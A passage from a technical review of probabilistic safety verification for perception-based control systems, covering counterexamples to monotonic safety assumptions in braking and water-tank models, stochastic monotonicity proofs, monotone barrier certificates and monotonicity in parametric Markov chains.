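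- If the first reading failed, the car is still moving at 8 m/s. It reaches 4 m at 5 m/s or more and crashes.
- If both readings succeeded, it reaches 7 m at 2 m/s. It then gets three more useful readings, at 7, 5 and 3 m, and any one of them stops it.
- If only the first succeeded, it reaches 7 m at 5 m/s and has one useful reading left.

The two safety probabilities are therefore

```
From 9 m/s:   p·p + (1 − p)·p  =  p
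From 8 m/s:   p·[ p·(1 − (1 − p)³) + (1 − p)·p ]  =  p²(1 + 2p − 3p² + p³)
```

With p = 0.5, they are 0.5 and 0.34375. The printed proof by Cleaveland and colleagues swaps the labels of the two starting states in these calculations, but its final inequality has the correct direction.

The faster car is safer for every p between 0 and 1. The slower car is safe only if its first reading succeeds, which has probability p, and it can still crash afterwards, so its safety probability is less than p. The gap between the two cars is largest, at 0.18, when p is about 0.35, and shrinks to 0.01 at p = 0.9. A better detector can make the violation small, but only a detector that never misses can remove it.

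The safety probabilities for nearby speeds, again with p = 0.5, show how local the problem is:

| Starting speed | Safety probability from 20 m |
|---|---|
| 10 m/s | 0.250 |
| 9 m/s | 0.500 |
| 8 m/s | 0.344 |
| 7 m/s | 0.562 |
| 6 m/s | 0.781 |

The speed order is right for nine of the ten pairs of speeds in the table, but wrong for 8 and 9 m/s. If the car could enter this situation at either of those speeds and the model left the choice open, trimming would delete the step to 8 m/s, the supposedly safer option, and give a minimum of 0.5 when the true minimum is 0.344.

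### A water tank that is safer nearly empty

In the water-tank system, the level w in each tank changes by

```
w[t+1] = w[t] − out + in
```

where the outflow is constant and the inflow is a fixed amount if the controller is filling that tank and zero otherwise. The controller starts filling a tank when its perceived level is below a lower threshold and stops when the level reaches an upper one. If several tanks look low, it chooses the one that looks emptiest.

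In the experiments, Cleaveland and colleagues simulate a learned sensor by adding random errors to the true water level, without using a neural network. The errors vary more in the middle of the tank than near the top or bottom. The sensor also occasionally reports a completely full or completely empty tank, as a camera might because of reflections. Their perception model sorts the errors into 15 categories, one for each whole number from −6 to 6 and one for each of the two spurious reports. They estimate the probability of each category from 100 trials at every water level.

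The counterexample reduces this to one tank with a capacity of 100, which loses 3 units in each of four steps and gains 40 whenever the controller fills it. The sensor reports "empty" with probability 0.4 and "full" with probability 0.6 whatever the true level, so it gives no information. The controller fills the tank after an "empty" report, which happens with probability 0.4 at each step.

Starting from level 10, the tank runs dry if no refill comes in four steps, which has probability 0.6⁴ = 0.1296. It overflows if three or four refills come, which has probability 0.1792. The safety probability is therefore 0.6912. From level 40, the tank cannot run dry because it loses at most 12 units, but two refills make it overflow. It stays safe only if at most one refill comes, which has probability 0.4752. The water-level order ranks level 40 above level 10 because 40 is closer to the middle, but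 the safety probability is much higher from level 10.

The safest levels in this example are 13 to 25, with a safety probability of 0.821. At these levels, the tank holds enough water for four steps without a refill and has room for two refills. A half-full tank is no safer than one at level 40. A step with a refill raises the level by a net 37 units, while a step without one lowers it by 3, so the tank needs far more empty space than water.

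Cleaveland and colleagues acknowledge that the middle is almost never the safest level, because inflow, outflow, sensor errors and the controller's choices are all asymmetric. They chose disproportionate flows to make the effect obvious. In their 2023 work on runtime monitors, they use tanks of the same size with an inflow of 13.5 and an outflow of 4.3. With those flows in the counterexample, the order is correct for this pair. A tank at 40 is certain to stay safe for four steps, while a tank at 10 runs dry if the first three reports are all "full", so its safety probability is 0.784.

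### Boundaries between braking modes and detection bins

Cleaveland and colleagues attribute the two braking examples to boundaries between braking modes and between detection bins, which are ranges of distance over which the perception model uses a single detection probability. A small change in distance or speed can move the car across one of these boundaries, and the resulting change in braking or detection can outweigh the direct effect of being closer or faster.

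The speed example fits this explanation. One car lands on the boundary of the hard-braking zone and the other lands a metre outside it. But both cars start 9 m from that boundary, so an engineer could not avoid the problem just by leaving cells next to a boundary untrimmed. Every car that gets close to the obstacle eventually crosses into the hard-braking zone, and the important factors are its speed and the room it has left when it does.

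The distance example fits less well, because its order fails even without jumps. Its detection curve is rounded and so jumps at every metre, but the smooth curve 1 − d/20 has the same values at whole-metre distances and gives the same 0.315 and 0.2955. The order fails because detection falls steeply with distance. This matters for real detectors, whose performance changes gradually. Cleaveland and colleagues (2025) observe that perception varies continuously within the discrete states of a model, so the jumps at bin edges are partly a product of the modelling. Narrower bins would make those jumps smaller but would not help where the detector's real performance falls steeply.

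The tank example involves no boundary of either kind. The order simply puts the safest level in the wrong place.

The intuitive order can still describe the overall trend across a wide range of starting states. *Safe Driving in Occluded Environments* (2025) reports Monte Carlo simulations of a car approaching an intersection where it may have to brake for a pedestrian. The probability of safety is estimated from many random runs, each covering 10 seconds in steps of 0.05 seconds. It generally rises as the car starts further away or slower, because the car can then stop more easily before the intersection. But trimming compares neighbouring cells, and the order can reverse between two neighbours even when the general trend holds, as it does between 8 and 9 m/s.

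### Checking every scheduler

The counterexamples show that the orders can fail. To measure how often they fail in the models that a verifier would trim in practice, Cleaveland and colleagues built a small version of each system and listed every scheduler. For each pair of cells that trimming had compared, with one ranked above the other, they calculated the safety probability from both cells under every scheduler. They then measured the share of schedulers under which the higher-ranked cell was at least as safe as the other.

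The braking model had 17 pairs and 11,664 schedulers. The order was right under every scheduler for 15 of the pairs, and under 50% and 65.6% of schedulers for the other two. Trimming raised the minimum safety probability from 0.986 to 0.990, making the system look slightly safer than it did in the full model.

The tank model had a single tank with a capacity of 30, divided into cells 5 units wide. It had 1,024 schedulers and five pairs:

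| Higher-ranked cell | Lower-ranked cell | Share of schedulers under which the order was right |
|---|---|---|
| 5–10 | 0–5 | 1.0 |
| 10–15 | 5–10 | 0.934 |
| 15–20 | 10–15 | 0.813 |
| 15–20 | 20–25 | 0.881 |
| 20–25 | 25–30 | 1.0 |

The order was most reliable near the top and bottom of the tank, where one of the two cells is next to an unsafe level. Trimming raised the minimum safety probability from 0.261 to 0.303.

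The row with the lowest share compares two cells on opposite sides of the midpoint, 15, and equally far from it. Cleaveland and colleagues define the order only between levels in the same half of the tank, so it does not rank these cells, but the trimming in the experiment treated the upper one as safer. Some of the increase from 0.261 to 0.303 may therefore come from this extra comparison, and the published figures do not show how much.

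For the braking model, Cleaveland and colleagues think the two unreliable pairs probably lie near a braking threshold, though they do not identify the cells. The set-up supports this, because their perception model uses distance bins 10 m wide and the car starts only 9 m from the obstacle, so it probably stays in one bin, with constant detection, for the whole run. If the braking force were also constant, the proof for constant detection and braking would carry over from individual states to cells, and trimming could not have raised the minimum.

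### Why a mostly correct order does not limit the error

Averaged over the pairs, the order was correct for 95% of schedulers in the braking model and 93% in the tank model. These percentages are of little use for judging how far trimming can raise the estimate.

One reason is that they count all schedulers equally, while the minimum depends only on the worst ones. With a share of 0.934, the order is still wrong under about 68 of the 1,024 schedulers, and the minimising scheduler may be one of them. But a low share can be harmless. A scheduler may make good choices after the lower-ranked cell and bad choices after the higher-ranked one. Such a scheduler counts against the order even if the higher-ranked cell has the higher minimum safety probability.

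The change in the minimum is better evidence. Trimming with a correct order leaves the minimum unchanged, so the increases in both models prove that at least one comparison was wrong under a minimising scheduler. A model checker could identify the harmful deletions by comparing the minimum safety probabilities of the two cells in each pair. Cleaveland and colleagues do not report those probabilities.

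The share also doesn't measure the size of each mistake. The braking model had the least reliable pairs, with shares of 0.5 and 0.656, but trimming raised its minimum by only 0.004. Trimming raised the tank model's minimum by 0.042, about ten times as much, although none of its shares was below 0.813.

In the table of speeds, one wrong pair out of ten raised the estimate by 0.156. Adding 90 correctly ordered pairs elsewhere in the model would bring the proportion of correct pairs to 99% without reducing that error. In an extreme case, one wrong comparison at the start of a run could delete a step to certain failure and keep a step to certain safety. The estimate would then be 1 instead of 0, however many other pairs were correctly ordered.

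Whether an error is small also depends on which probability the engineer cares about. Trimming the model raises the estimated safety probability from 0.986 to 0.990, a change of less than half a percent, but it lowers the estimated chance of a collision from 1.4% to 1.0%, a drop of more than a quarter. If a system has to meet a limit on its failure rate, that error could determine whether it passes.

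Cleaveland and colleagues argue that the monotonicity assumption can be useful even if it fails in some states, and their larger experiments support this by comparing trimmed estimates with simulated crash rates. Those comparisons test the whole model, including any conservatism the abstraction adds before trimming, so they do not show whether the individual rankings are right. The larger models also have too many schedulers to repeat the exhaustive check.

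## When a stronger perturbation provably means less safety

An engineer's ranking of states can be wrong, as the braking cars and the water tank showed, and checking it under every scheduler is practical only for tiny models. For some systems, though, a short proof shows that the safety probability falls as the state gets worse and as a perturbation parameter grows. The proof needs only conditions on a single step of the system, which are much easier to check than whole runs.

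### Conditions on a single step

Consider a Markov chain with partially ordered states and a perturbation parameter θ. Higher states are worse here, which reverses the ranking used for trimming. Over any number of steps, the safety probability never rises as the state gets worse or as θ grows, provided that:

1. for every θ, a worse state leads to stochastically worse successors;
2. every state worse than an unsafe one is also unsafe;
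3. from every state, a larger θ makes the successors stochastically worse.

If the states are levels on a line, "stochastically worse" means stochastic dominance, where the worse next state is at least as likely as the other to lie above any given level. A single threshold no longer works with several variables, so *Stochastic Partial Ordering* (Kamae and Krengel, 1978) uses averages. It defines one random state as stochastically smaller than another if every bounded increasing function has an equal or lower average under the first. The two definitions agree when the states lie on a line.

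Comparing the variables one at a time isn't enough to show that one case is stochastically worse than another. Suppose one car is equally likely to be near and slow or far and fast, and another is equally likely to be near and fast or far and slow. Both cars have the same chance of being near and the same chance of being fast. But neither is stochastically worse, because only the second can be both near and fast, while the first is always either near or fast.

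The proof is an induction on the number of steps. Let V_k(x, θ) be the safety probability over k steps from state x, and P_θ(x, y) the probability of moving from x to y. V_k is 0 in every unsafe state. In a safe state, V_0 is 1 and

```
V_{k+1}(x, θ) = Σ_y P_θ(x, y) · V_k(y, θ)
```

V_0 cannot rise as the state gets worse, because every state worse than an unsafe one is unsafe. Assume the same of V_k, and let y be worse than x. If y is unsafe, its safety probability is 0, which is no higher than that of x. If y is safe, then x is safe too, and V_{k+1} at each state is the average of V_k over the next states. The successors of y are stochastically worse, so its average is no higher.

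For the parameter, let θ′ be larger than θ and assume that V_k never rises with the parameter. Then

```
V_{k+1}(x, θ) = Σ_y P_θ(x, y)  · V_k(y, θ)
              ≥ Σ_y P_θ′(x, y) · V_k(y, θ)
              ≥ Σ_y P_θ′(x, y) · V_k(y, θ′) = V_{k+1}(x, θ′)
```

The first inequality holds because θ′ makes the successors worse and V_k does not rise with the state. The last inequality follows from the assumption about V_k and the parameter.

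The argument about the parameter therefore depends on the ranking of states. If the ranking is wrong, a parameter that always pushes the system towards worse-ranked states can make it safer. Suppose that at each step, a system at level 1 fails with probability 0.1, moves to level 2 with probability θ, and otherwise stays at level 1. Level 2 is ranked worse, but the system shuts down safely there. Over two steps, the safety probability from level 1 is 0.81 + 0.1θ, which rises with θ. Fog could have this effect on a car that switches to a slow fallback mode when its camera detects too little.

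A chain that satisfies the condition on successors is stochastically monotone. Daduna and Szekli, in *Dependence ordering for Markov processes on partially ordered spaces*, trace the idea to Daley's *Stochastically monotone Markov Chains* (1968). Kamihigashi and Stachurski (2024) still use it in *Quantitative Convergence Rates for Stochastically Monotone Markov Chains*, where they bound how far apart the distributions of such processes can be.

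### An example with four levels

Suppose a system has levels 0 to 3 and is unsafe at 3, which it never leaves. At every step it rises one level with probability θ and otherwise stays put. The probability that the next level lies above a given threshold is:

| Current level | Above 0 | Above 1 | Above 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | θ | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | θ | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | θ |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

No column decreases from top to bottom, so a worse level leads to stochastically worse successors. *Income distribution dynamics* (Dardanoni, 1995) applies the same test to a whole transition matrix, requiring each row to stochastically dominate the row above it. The other two conditions also hold, because no entry falls as θ grows and no level is worse than 3.

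From level 1, the system fails within two steps only if it rises both times, so its safety probability is 1 − θ². If θ is between 0.1 and 0.3, the probability lies between 0.91 and 0.99, and a verifier who wants a lower bound needs to check only θ = 0.3. Over three steps, the safety probability is 1 − 3θ² + 2θ³, which ranges from 0.784 to 0.972 and is again lowest at θ = 0.3.

The bound also holds if θ changes from one step to the next. With values θ₁ and θ₂, two-step safety is 1 − θ₁θ₂, which is at least 0.91 when both values are at most 0.3. In an interval Markov decision process of this kind, an adversary therefore minimizes safety by choosing the top of the interval at every step.

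Running two copies of the system on the same random numbers also shows the result. *Subgeometric ergodicity of Markov chains* (2007) gives a general construction in which the copy that starts lower never overtakes the other. In the example, both copies use the same random number between 0 and 1 at each step, and a copy's level rises if that number exceeds 1 − θ. With draws of 0.80 and 0.95 from level 1, the copy with θ = 0.1 rises once and survives, while the copy with θ = 0.3 rises twice and fails. No sequence of draws makes the copy with θ = 0.1 fail while the other survives. In *Stochastic Inequalities on Partially Ordered Spaces*, Kamae, Krengel and O'Brien (1977) developed this kind of pairing for partially ordered states and used it to compare random processes.

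*Stochastic Comparisons between hitting times for Markov Chains and words' occurrences* (2012) explains that two chains can be comparable even when neither is stochastically monotone, as long as some stochastically monotone chain lies between them. Multiplying the transition matrices preserves the comparison, so it extends from one step to any number. To apply this to safety, we can merge all unsafe states into a single worst state that the system never leaves. The probability of being in that state after k steps is then the probability of failing within k steps.

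The conditions are sufficient but not necessary. Suppose a repair crew returns the four-level system from level 2 to level 0, unless it rises to level 3 first. Level 2 now has better successors than level 1 in most runs, which breaks the condition on successors. But the two-step safety probabilities from levels 0, 1 and 2 are 1, 1 − θ² and 1 − θ. These are still in the expected order and never increase with θ.

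When θ is the chance of a missed detection, a car with a single braking force and the same detection rate at every distance meets all three conditions, so a higher miss rate provably means less safety from every starting state. A controller that responds more strongly to greater danger, like the one with two braking strengths, tends to break the condition on successors. Good controllers often respond this way, so the proof may fail for a well-designed system.

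### The worst case within a radius

Some perturbation parameters need no such proof. In robustness analysis, the parameter is often a radius r, and an adversary may choose any disturbance of size at most r. Every disturbance allowed at r = 0.02 is also allowed at r = 0.03. Worst-case safety is the minimum over all allowed disturbances, so it can only fall or stay level as r grows. This follows from the definition of a minimum, so it holds for any plant, controller or neural network.

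The same reasoning does not apply to random errors of a given size. Suppose a car has 3.2 seconds left before a collision and brakes only if its sensor reads 3 seconds or less. If the sensor's error is uniform between −0.1 and 0.1 seconds, the car never brakes. If the error is uniform between −0.5 and 0.5 seconds, it brakes 30% of the time. If it needs to brake then, the noisier sensor is safer. An adversary who can choose any error up to 0.5 seconds can still prevent braking, so worst-case safety does not improve. Zhi and colleagues' simulations use random errors within a radius, so nesting does not guarantee that their failure counts rise with the radius.

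Nesting also makes it quick to find the largest acceptable radius. Suppose the candidates are the 128 radii from 0 to 0.127 in steps of 0.001, and the system is known to meet its requirement at radius 0. Checking 0.064 rules out half of them, because the answer is at least 0.064 if the system passes and at most 0.063 if it fails. Each further check halves the remaining candidates, so seven checks are enough. If the true limit is 0.037, the checks are at 0.064 (fail), 0.032 (pass), 0.048 (fail), 0.040 (fail), 0.036 (pass), 0.038 (fail) and 0.037 (pass).

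This bisection assumes that each check gives the true worst case. A neural-network verifier usually gives only a lower bound on safety, and that bound can be looser at some radii than at others. Plain interval arithmetic preserves the nesting, because a larger input box gives a larger output box at every layer. But a tool that chooses different cells for each radius, or stops at a time limit, may produce a tighter bound at 0.04 than at 0.03. Katz and colleagues' collision bounds likewise depended heavily on how finely their algorithm split the cells.

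Suppose the required safety probability is 0.92, and the computed lower bounds are 0.90 at radius 0.03 and 0.93 at radius 0.04. True worst-case safety at 0.03 must then also be at least 0.93. A verifier can tighten the bounds by assigning each radius the highest lower bound computed at that radius or any larger one. Bisection might never compute the bound at 0.04, because it searches smaller radii after a failure at 0.03. The radius it returns still meets the requirement, provided the tool certified it, but may be smaller than necessary.

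Fog at a fixed density turns each image into a single altered image, not a set that includes the versions at lower densities, so safety may be higher at density 0.5 than at 0.3. Suppose the safety probability is 0.99 in clear air, 0.93 at density 0.3 and 0.95 at density 0.5, where the car switches to its fallback mode. An engineer who requires 0.94 and checks only density 0.5 would approve the system for every density up to 0.5, even though it falls short at 0.3. The minimum safety probability over all densities up to 0.5 does fit the nested case, but finding it requires checking the densities in between or proving that safety falls with density.

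### Bounding successors from two corners

Monotonicity can also help a verifier who makes no assumptions about which states are safer. An abstraction has to include every cell that the system might reach from a given cell, and finding them normally requires a search over all the states in the starting cell. *Specification-guided Verification and Abstraction Refinement of Mixed Monotone Stochastic Systems* (Dutreix and Coogan, 2019) replaces that search with calculations at two of its corners.

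Their method applies to an update F that is mixed monotone, which means that its increasing and decreasing effects can be separated. Formally, there must be a function g(x, y) that never falls as x grows, never rises as y grows, and equals F(x) when y = x. If a is the lowest corner of a cell and b the highest, then every state x in the cell satisfies

```
g(a, b) ≤ F(x) ≤ g(b, a)
```

The left-hand inequality holds because raising the first argument from a to x and lowering the second from b to x cannot decrease g. The right-hand inequality follows in the same way.

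For a car that brakes lightly at 3 m/s² with a one-second step, the next distance is d − v and the next speed is v − 3. The next distance rises with d and falls with v, so the separated form puts the speed that is subtracted into the second argument, written here with a hat:

```
g((d, v), (d̂, v̂)) = (d − v̂, v − 3)
```

The lowest corner of the cell from 20 to 25 m and 8 to 10 m/s is (20, 8), and the highest is (25, 10). The formula gives (10, 5) and (17, 7), which are the exact limits on the car's next distance and speed.

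The box can be much too large when the braking force depends on the state. Suppose the car brakes at 10 m/s² if it has 3 seconds or less before a collision and at 3 m/s² otherwise. The next speed is the larger of 0 and v − b(d/v̂), where b is the braking force, and the two corners give a range from 0 to 7 m/s. With distances from 10 to 17 m, the box overlaps eight cells, but the car can reach only three of them, as shown in the analysis of the same cell for trimming. The box includes the other five because it allows combinations of distance and speed that never occur, such as a car 10 m away that is still moving at 7 m/s.

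Dutreix and Coogan then add random noise to the update. The noise must be independent across variables, and in each variable its distribution must be symmetric with a single peak at its centre. The probability of landing in a target cell is then highest when the noise is centred as close as possible to the middle of that cell, and lowest when it is centred as far away as possible. Computing each bound takes only two evaluations of a distribution function per variable.

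A smaller cell gives tighter bounds on the probability that the next distance is between 15 and 20 m under light braking with normally distributed position noise (standard deviation 1 m). From the large cell, the noise-free next distance is between 10 and 17 m, so the bounds are practically 0 and 0.976. From a smaller cell, with distances of 24 to 25 m and speeds of 8 to 8.5 m/s, it is between 15.5 and 17 m, which raises the lower bound to 0.691 and leaves the upper bound at 0.976.

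The result is an interval Markov decision process that contains the real system's behaviour, so it gives upper and lower bounds on the safety probability from every cell. If a required probability falls between the two bounds, the algorithm splits the cells that contribute most to the uncertainty and repeats the calculation. Unlike trimming, this cannot make the system look safer than it is, because the ordering only speeds up the calculation of a valid interval. The drawback is that it can need many cells. Lavaei, Soudjani and colleagues (2021) point out in *Automated Verification and Synthesis of Stochastic Hybrid Systems* that the work of building such an abstraction grows exponentially with the number of state variables.

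### Monotone barrier certificates

Systems with thousands of variables need a method that avoids a full grid. *Scalable Neural Safety Certification via Monotonicity* offers one for deterministic systems in which a higher state or a higher input always leads to a next state at least as high. The unsafe set must also be upper-closed, meaning that any state above an unsafe one is also unsafe. A road network fits this description if a segment becomes unsafe above a certain traffic density, but the water tank does not, because its level can be too low as well as too high.

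The method uses a non-probabilistic barrier certificate, a function B that is low on the starting states, high on the unsafe ones, and never crosses a threshold between the two as the system runs. By the main theorem, a monotone system with an upper-closed unsafe set is safe under every permitted disturbance if and only if it has a certificate that is itself monotone. For a safe system, one such certificate is low on the set of all reachable states and the states below them, and high elsewhere. This set contains no unsafe states, because any reachable state above an unsafe one would also be unsafe. The system cannot leave the set, because a state below a reachable one moves to a state below another reachable one.

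The theorem guarantees that a certificate exists, but a computer may not find it. The search divides the state space into boxes and trains a neural network to act as B, using an architecture that forces its output to be monotone. The network only has to satisfy conditions at the lowest and highest corners of the boxes, and a simulator supplies the next state from each corner. Meeting all the conditions exactly proves the system safe. Failing to meet them is inconclusive, because the corner conditions are stricter than necessary and training may fail to converge.

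A parameter K sets how many consecutive steps the certificate considers. With K = 1, B must stay below the threshold after every step that starts below it. With larger K, B must stay below the threshold only after K consecutive states below it. On a two-segment road with four boxes, the method succeeded in 0.05 seconds with K = 100 but failed with K = 1, which needed 103,000 boxes.

The published benchmarks include much larger systems:

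| System | State variables | K | Role of the input | Simulator queries | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Population model | 100 | 2 | none | 107 | 10 s |
| Population model | 2,000 | 100 | none | 2,301 | 62 s |
| Ribosome flow model | 1,000 | 5,000 | none | 16,001 | 3.9 h |
| Freeway traffic | 1,000 | 50,000 | disturbance | 151,001 | 542 s |
| Power-grid oscillators | 13,659 | 2 | control | 13,666 | 787 s |

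Two rival methods that do not use monotonicity either ran out of memory or failed to converge within 12 hours on the five systems. Both could solve the population model with two variables but did not converge with three. Assuming monotonicity therefore helps a lot when the assumption is true.

Another theorem shows that the number of queries grows linearly with the number of variables n, provided the number of boxes does not grow with n. The published counts all equal n + 3K + 1. In the traffic example, 150,000 of the 151,001 queries come from the 3K term, and only about a thousand come from the size of the network.

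The largest case is also easier than its size suggests, because its input is a control, not a disturbance. The certificate shows that some sequence of inputs keeps the 13,659 oscillators safe. In a monotone system the lowest input leads to the lowest next state, so if any sequence works, applying the lowest input at every step works too. The traffic example is the larger test of safety under disturbance, since the certificate must cover every possible inflow of cars. Even there, one simulated run with the highest starting densities and the highest inflow covers all the others for the same number of steps. The certificate is needed to extend that result to an unlimited period.

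*Scalable Neural Safety Certification via Monotonicity* argues that assuming monotonicity loses little generality, because any system can be embedded in a larger monotone one. The embedding separates increasing from decreasing effects, much as the function g does. This separation can introduce behaviour that the real system lacks, like the five extra cells in the braking example, so a safe system may have no certificate.

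### Certificates from recorded runs

*Trajectory-Based Safety of Monotone Systems* (Galarza-Jimenez, Zamani and Jafarpour, 2026) builds safety certificates from recorded runs, which helps when no simulator that can start from any state is available. The recorded runs need not be safe. Without disturbances, a run that starts below a recorded run stays below it at every step, so each recording gives information about all the starting states beneath it. The method turns the recordings into functions that never increase along a run, then searches for a combination that separates the starting states from the unsafe ones. The paper tests it on population models and traffic networks.

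Disturbances complicate the comparison, because the recordings do not show which disturbances occurred. The method therefore assumes known limits on how strongly the next state can respond to changes in the current state and the disturbance, written L_x and L_w. If D_w is the range of possible disturbances, two runs from the same start can differ after t steps by at most

```
L_w · D_w · (1 + L_x + L_x² + … + L_x^(t−1))
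```

in any variable. With L_w = 1, D_w = 0.1 and L_x = 0.9, the difference never exceeds 1. With L_x = 1.1, the bound is already 5.7 after 20 steps. Recorded runs are therefore most informative for systems that dampen disturbances.

### A certificate is not a probability

When the inputs are disturbances, both kinds of 2026 certificate prove that no permitted disturbance can make the system unsafe, but they do not estimate how likely failure is. If a detector can miss an obstacle at any reading, the permitted disturbances include a run in which it misses every time. The braking car then has no certificate, although its safety probability from 26 m was 0.962.

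Barrier certificates for stochastic systems, such as those Zhi and colleagues compute, give a probability. But in 2021 Lavaei and colleagues still listed monotonicity in stochastic systems with digital and physical parts as an open problem in the field.

A certificate for bounded disturbances can still give a safety probability if we know how often the disturbances stay within the bound. Suppose the disturbance exceeds the bound with probability at most 0.001 at each step. Over 100 steps, the chance of exceeding it at least once is at most 0.1, so the safety probability is at least 0.9. This estimate is conservative because it counts every excessive disturbance as a failure. The 0.001 has to come from measurements of the disturbance.

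## Safety as a function of a transition probability

An engineer with a finite model of a system can test directly whether safety rises with the detection rate, even when the system is not stochastically monotone. The test is to replace the detection rate with a variable p, write the safety probability as a formula in p, and check whether that probability ever falls as p grows.

The solution function of such a parametric Markov chain maps each set of parameter values to a safety probability. For the car that starts 20 m away at 8 m/s and has two braking strengths, the solution function came up in the counterexample to the speed order:

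```
f(p) = p²(1 + 2p − 3p² + p³)
```

The derivative of f is p(2 + 6p − 12p² + 5p³). The factor in brackets is 2 at p = 0, rises until p is about 0.31, and then falls to 1 at p = 1. It is therefore always positive, so f increases over the whole range. If measurements show only that p lies between 0.6 and 0.9, evaluating f at those two values bounds the safety probability between 0.481 and 0.890.

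The safety probability is thus monotone in the detection probability, although the same example showed that it is not monotone in the speed.

### The worst corner of a box

Real detectors do better at close range, so one p for all distances is crude. Let a be the chance of a detection beyond 11 m, where the car brakes lightly, and b the chance at 11 m or less, where it brakes hard. The solution function becomes

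```
f(a, b) = a · [ a · (1 − (1 − b)³) + (1 − a) · b ]
```

which rises with both a and b. If a is between 0.5 and 0.7 and b is between 0.8 and 0.95, the possible values form a rectangle. The corner with both at their lowest gives the minimum safety probability, 0.448, and the opposite corner gives the maximum, 0.689.

Monotonicity saves much more computation as the number of parameters grows. A perception model with separate detection rates for 20 combinations of distance and recent readings has a parameter box with 2²⁰ corners, more than a million. If safety rises with every rate, a verifier needs to check only one corner for a lower bound. Monotonicity in only some of the parameters also helps. Spel, Junges and Katoen (2019) point out in *Are Parametric Markov Chains Monotonic?* that monotonicity in k out of n + k parameters leaves a problem with only n dimensions.

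When each parameter appears in only one state, the minimum is always at a corner of the box of parameter values, and monotonicity identifies which one. When several states share a parameter, the minimum may be inside the box. Spel and colleagues give a small example in which a first attempt succeeds with probability p and, if it fails, a second succeeds with probability 1 − p. The chance of success is p + (1 − p)², which is 0.79 at p = 0.3 and 0.91 at p = 0.9. Checking only these two ends of the interval would give a minimum of 0.79, but the true minimum is 0.75, at p = 0.5.

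### When a detection makes the car less safe

A better detector could make a car heading for an obstacle less safe. A detection at long range only slows the car down, so it helps only if the slower car is safer from the next position. This condition, called the speed order, does not always hold.

Under the same braking rule, 3 m/s² beyond 11 m and 10 m/s² at 11 m or less, a car starts 31 m away at 10 m/s. The first reading succeeds with probability r, and every later one with probability 0.3. If the first reading misses, the car is 21 m away at 10 m/s. It then reaches exactly 11 m, where a single detection stops it, so its safety probability is 0.300. If the first reading succeeds, the car is 21 m away at 7 m/s and then reaches 14 m, still outside the hard-braking zone. It needs at least two more detections after the first to stop, and its safety probability is 0.256. The overall safety probability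 therefore falls as r rises.

A detector that improves equally at all distances still makes this car safer, and once the later readings succeed at least 40% of the time, the early detection helps as well. With a weaker light brake, even a uniform improvement can do harm. Suppose the car brakes at only 1 m/s² beyond 11 m and starts 29 m away at 9 m/s. If it misses the obstacle at 29 m, it arrives at 11 m two seconds after the start and stops if the reading there succeeds. If it detects the obstacle at 29 m, it arrives at 12 m instead, brakes lightly at best, and reaches 5 m too fast to stop. The safety probability is

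```
(1 − p) · p
```

which is 0.25 for a detector that works half the time and 0.09 for one that works 90% of the time. With a perfect detector, the car always crashes.

The example shows that when braking strength depends on distance, detecting obstacles more often does not always improve safety, so a verifier has to check each model. Nobody should build this particular controller, and taking several readings a second would remove the problem.

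### From single states to the whole chain

One complete method computes the solution function, differentiates it, and uses a solver to check whether the derivative is ever negative. This was easy for the braking formula, but in larger models the solution function can be enormous, and Spel and colleagues found the running time unsatisfactory even for medium-sized problems. Their algorithm instead works on one state at a time.

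It works with the probability of reaching a set of target states. In the braking model the target can be a safe stop, since every run ends in either a stop or a crash. Write V(t) for the probability of reaching the target from state t, and P(s, t) for the probability of moving from s to t. The chain is locally increasing in p at state s if

```
Σ over next states t:   (dP(s, t)/dp) · V(t)  ≥  0
```

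for every value of p in the region of interest. Only the first step from s varies here, while the values of the next states stay fixed. If s leads to t₁ with probability p and to t₂ with probability 1 − p, the sum is V(t₁) − V(t₂). For a car, this is the safety probability after a detection minus the safety probability after a miss.

Spel and colleagues prove that if every state is locally increasing, the solution function increases with p. Their proof extends the one-step condition to longer and longer runs. Differentiating the equations for V gives a shorter explanation:

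```
dV(start)/dp = Σ over states s:  (expected visits to s) · (local sum at s)
```

The expected number of visits to a state is never negative, so the total cannot be negative if no local sum is negative. In the example with two attempts, the run always visits the first state, where the local sum is 1 − (1 − p) = p. It visits the second state with probability 1 − p, and the local sum there is −1 because a higher p makes the second attempt less likely to succeed. The total is p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1, which is negative below p = 0.5 and positive above it.

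### Ordering the states automatically

To find the sign of a local sum, the algorithm needs to determine which next state is better, but not by how much. It therefore ranks one state below another if the first is no more likely to reach the target at any parameter value in the region. This ranking resembles the monotonic safety assumption of Cleaveland and colleagues, but the algorithm derives it from the model, so an engineer doesn't have to guess it. It also differs from the order used in stochastic monotonicity, which must be defined before the safety analysis.

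The algorithm works backwards from the end of the run. The value of a state is a weighted average of the values of its next states, so it lies between the worst and the best of them. For the car that starts at 20 m and 8 m/s, the steps are:

1. At 3 m and 2 m/s, a detection leads to a stop and a miss to a crash, so this state ranks between the two. The same is true at 7 m and 5 m/s. Both states have value p, and standard preprocessing merges them.
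2. At 5 m and 2 m/s, a detection leads to a stop and a miss to the state at 3 m, so this state ranks above the one at 3 m.
3. At 7 m and 2 m/s, a miss leads to the state at 5 m, so this state ranks higher still.
4. At 12 m and 5 m/s, a detection leads to 7 m at 2 m/s and a miss to 7 m at 5 m/s. The first ranks above the second by the previous steps.
5. At 20 m and 8 m/s, a detection leads to 12 m at 5 m/s, and a miss leads to a certain crash.

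In every state, a detection leads to a better outcome than a missed detection, so the safety probability f(p) rises with the detection probability p. We can conclude this without knowing the formula for f or the value of p.

The structure of the model is often not enough to compare two states. Without the merge in the first step, for example, the algorithm could determine only that the state at 7 m and 5 m/s lies between a crash and a stop, and could not compare it with the state at 7 m and 2 m/s. In such cases, the algorithm makes three copies of the order, assuming in turn that the first state is worse, that the second is worse, and that they are equal. If safety rises with p in every completed copy, this holds whichever assumption is true, because each value of p falls under one of the three cases.

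If the copies disagree, the algorithm tries to prove or refute the assumption. Evaluating the chain at a few parameter values takes little computation and can refute it. To prove it, the algorithm can pass a small part of the model to a solver, or calculate an interval for each state's value and check whether the intervals overlap. For p between 0.6 and 0.9, the car at 7 m and 5 m/s is safe with probability at most 0.9, and the car at 7 m and 2 m/s is safe with probability at least 0.936, so the slower car is safer throughout the region.

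The algorithm works backwards from an end, which a model with loops may lack. It can sometimes eliminate a loop by calculating directly where runs leave it. Otherwise it places one state of the loop in the order and works out the rest from there. If a state has two possible next states and one is worse than the state itself, the other must be better, because the state's safety probability is a weighted average of theirs.

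### Why the general problem is hard

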